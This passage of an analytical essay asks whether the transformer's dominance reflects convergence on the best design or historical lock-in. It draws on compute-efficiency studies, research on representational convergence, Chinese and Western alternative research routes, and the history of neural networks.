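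Smith and colleagues conclude that computing power and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. Their evidence covers image classification only, and they compared their own results with other teams' published ones, which came from a slightly different dataset. If they are right, though, determinism about design faces a difficulty, because performance can't explain why one kind of network replaced another that performs equally well. The explanation may be convenience, since Smith and colleagues point out that a transformer can use similar components for pictures and text. In Arthur's model of increasing returns, small events have the most room to decide which design wins when the designs perform this similarly.

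### How much the transformer improved language models

The evidence from language models is much more favourable to determinism. By one widely cited estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation the weakened models needed. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before 2017.

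If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f(C), the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f(C). Most of the individual changes measured had gains below two, and these stayed about the same as the models grew. The gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer grew with scale, from 7.9 at a low level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a gain of 352 for the move to an early transformer.

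At that rate, a model that cost $10 million to train as a transformer would cost about $3.5 billion as an LSTM. A government could still order its laboratories to use LSTMs, but those laboratories would fall far behind. Dafoe's mechanism should work quickly when the difference is this large.

Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors to get a total gain of about 3,360-fold: 352 for the early transformer, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 for smaller improvements. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that small changes account for most of the gains.

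Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Compared with an LSTM, successive mixture-of-experts transformers appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency, because each is larger than the last and their advantage over the LSTM grows with size. The same models show no annual progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is.

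The factor of 352 is also uncertain. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far magnifies small errors in the measured trend. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM and left out later versions. They point out that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs, so a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap. Some of the transformer's measured advantage could therefore be a result of its popularity.

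The success of *Mamba-3* and other redesigned recurrent models partly supports this suspicion, but no plausible amount of tuning seems likely to close such a large gap entirely.

Gains that grow with scale are also easy to miss in small trials, so an export control could make it harder for a country to discover new designs, even if the control doesn't favour any particular network.

### Whether different models learn the same things

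Even if laboratories use different networks, those networks might come to represent the world in much the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and the distances between lists show which items the network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues think these distances are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the outside world only from its shadows, which correspond to the training data.

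The main test used by Huh and colleagues compares which images two networks place close together. It might take a photograph of a kitchen and find the ten photographs that each network places nearest to it. If four appear in both sets, the overlap is 0.4. Huh and colleagues averaged such scores across 78 vision models with different architectures, training goals and data. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more.

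Huh and colleagues found a similar trend when they used Wikipedia images and their captions to compare models trained only on text with models trained only on pictures. Better language models were more closely aligned with vision models, though the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that suit all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one.

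*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence between models came from how it was measured. Wider networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which increases the similarity that arises by chance on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match improves with depth even if the models are unrelated.

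To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, a picture of a kitchen was paired with the caption for a horse. They repeated the measurement many times and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the trend towards global convergence disappeared, as did the agreement about how far apart neighbouring items are. The agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Similarly, two people sketching a town from memory can agree about which shops are next to each other but draw very different maps.

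*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Sharing an architecture can therefore make models look alike before they learn anything, so similarity between transformers is poor evidence that reality forced them to agree. The exact scores may mislead, because Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates this measure.

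*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these statistical comparisons can't distinguish a model that represents an object from one that represents something that usually appears with it.

The most useful finding for the design of AGI is that different architectures can learn similar neighbourhoods. If the strong version of the proposal is true, this finding makes it less important, because a different political history might produce a different network that learned much the same things. But the finding gives no reason to expect the networks themselves to be the same, since Huh and colleagues' 78 models reached a similar result with many designs.

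### American and Chinese research routes

If politics had a large effect on model architecture, it should be easiest to find by comparing the United States and China. Their governments disagree about censorship, private ownership and the role of the state in research, and their laboratories have unequal access to chips. Yet the leading Chinese models, including those that DeepSeek fitted to its restricted chips, are mostly mixture-of-experts transformers, like the American models whose designs are public.

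Other Chinese research is less similar. A January 2025 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes leading Chinese scientists who doubt that large language models alone can lead to AGI. So state-backed institutes are also pursuing embodied AI, which learns by acting in a real or simulated world, and AI modeled on the brain. CSET warned that the United States could be at a disadvantage if language models do not lead to AGI.

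One such institute is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Song-Chun founded in 2020 after almost two decades at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its researchers aim to build systems that learn many tasks from little data, as children do. In 2024 they presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that tidies up and explores a virtual home without being given each task. The developers compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old.

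Brain-inspired research has moved closer to mainstream AI design. In September 2025 a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, whose units imitate the intermittent signals of nerve cells. The team built the smaller version from one of Alibaba's Qwen transformers, replacing its standard attention with kinds that need less computation, and trained it on Chinese chips. A state institute with a different theory of intelligence and a different chip supplier produced a model related to the hybrids that commercial laboratories were building.

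Dissenters in the West have taken a similar path. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, argues that a system that predicts words will never understand the physical world well enough. He prefers world models, which predict what will happen next and can use those predictions to plan. At Meta, his colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. It predicts an abstract description of the missing parts of a scene rather than every pixel. After further training on about 62 hours of robot data, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had no data from. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company for this research, and the company raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

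V-JEPA 2 differs from a language model in its data and its training goal, but its network is a vision transformer, a variant of the architecture most language models use. People who reject the usual theory of how to reach AGI can still choose the usual architecture, so a political decision to fund world models might change what the first AGI learns but not most of its internal design.

In late 2026 the leading general systems are still language models, many of which also handle images and sound. Embodied, brain-inspired and world-model approaches have produced interesting demonstrations, but none has matched language models across a wide range of cognitive work. This is some evidence that the mainstream design is better, but it is limited because the alternatives have had less money and computing power, and because tests of general ability, such as law exams, favour systems that communicate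 in text.

### How neural networks lost support and returned

A design can do badly for years because few people work on it, as happened with neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with support from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks could not do.

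The best-known limitation of a simple perceptron is that it cannot detect when exactly one of two switches is on. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold θ. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so θ must be at least 0. With only one switch on, the output should be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be above θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also above θ, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both switches are on.

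Minsky and Papert knew that a network with an extra layer can solve this problem, but they doubted that larger networks would prove useful, and there was no widely known way to train them. Funding and researchers moved to hand-written rules. Paul Werbos described how to train layered networks by backpropagation in a 1974 thesis, but the method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. Neural networks then fell out of favour again, and their lasting success began with the ImageNet contest of 2012.

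Differences between countries helped research on neural networks survive. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima developed a forerunner of convolutional networks at the public broadcaster NHK and published it in 1980, when neural networks were unfashionable in the United States. From 2004 a Canadian research institute funded a small programme under Hinton that included LeCun. Researchers might have taken longer to return to neural networks if every funder had followed American opinion.

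It is hard to know how much difference the delay made. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could perform about 160 million operations a second, so it would have needed about a century. This fits Dafoe's argument that neural networks depended on cheap computing, and that once computing was cheap somebody was likely to discover how useful they were. Better funding in the 1970s could not have produced modern image recognition, but it might have led to smaller applications sooner, such as reading handwritten cheques, and meant that more people were trained to use neural networks when fast enough chips arrived.

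So a neglected design can recover, at least if it is good enough and a few people keep working on it. But nobody can count the designs that were good enough and did not recover. The timing also weakens this history as a reason to dismiss the proposal. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the revival of 1986, and 43 before the success of 2012. A design that loses support today could recover just as slowly and be too late for the first AGI.

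### How to tell convergence from lock-in

Species can share a trait because they evolved it independently or because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Octopuses and humans independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, since their common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. Giraffes and mice both have seven neck bones because they inherited that number. The similar eyes are good evidence that the design works well, but the neck bones are much weaker evidence because neither species evolved that number independently.

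Today's language models are similar mainly because they share an origin. All the transformers descend from the design that a team at Google published in 2017. Laboratories read the same papers, hire from the same universities and have mostly trained on the same company's chips. Even the recent move to hybrids was not independent, because laboratories in two rival countries drew on the same work. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet in 2024, and the Allen Institute in the United States and Moonshot and Alibaba in China then used it or built on it.

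Similarity alone can't distinguish convergence, where the common design is simply the best, from lock-in. Suppose someone considers the two equally likely. Under either, laboratories that share papers, staff and chips would build similar models, perhaps with 95% probability, so observing similar models leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that an isolated laboratory has an 80% chance of arriving at the same design under convergence and a 20% chance under lock-in. If it does, the odds become four to one in favour of convergence. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why one independent case is stronger evidence than dozens of laboratories that learn from each other.

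| Observation | Expected if the design is best | Expected under lock-in | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers tune a rival as thoroughly as the transformer | The rival still loses | The rival catches up or wins | Hybrids win several comparisons; LSTMs have had no such effort |
| Chips appear that favour different operations | Laboratories keep the usual design | Designs follow the chips | Chinese chips are in use, but mostly for similar models |
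| A group with little outside contact builds a general model | It arrives at a similar design | It arrives at something different | No clear case |
| A clearly better design becomes available | Laboratories adopt it quickly | They keep the old one despite the loss | Transformers replaced LSTMs quickly; some laboratories have adopted hybrids |

The last row is evidence against strong lock-in, where laboratories can't switch from the transformer even to something much better. A narrower lock-in is still possible, where laboratories can change the network but can't give up the large matrix multiplications that suit their chips.

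The chip test could also mislead if Huawei's chips come to favour the same operations as Nvidia's. The isolated group is even harder to find, because any team able to build a general model will have read about transformers. Brains did develop independently of transformers, and Huh and colleagues review research that finds similarities between brains and artificial networks. But those similarities are in how the two represent sights and sounds, and a brain and a transformer can represent an edge in a picture in similar ways without sharing an architecture.

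Thorough tuning is the most practical test because it needs neither a new chip nor an isolated country. A funder could give several teams the same data and the same large budget, assign each a different design to improve for a year, and then compare the results at several sizes. Until recently this would have needed hundreds of scarce engineers. AI research agents could now do much of the work, though the funder would have to check that they tuned every design equally thoroughly.
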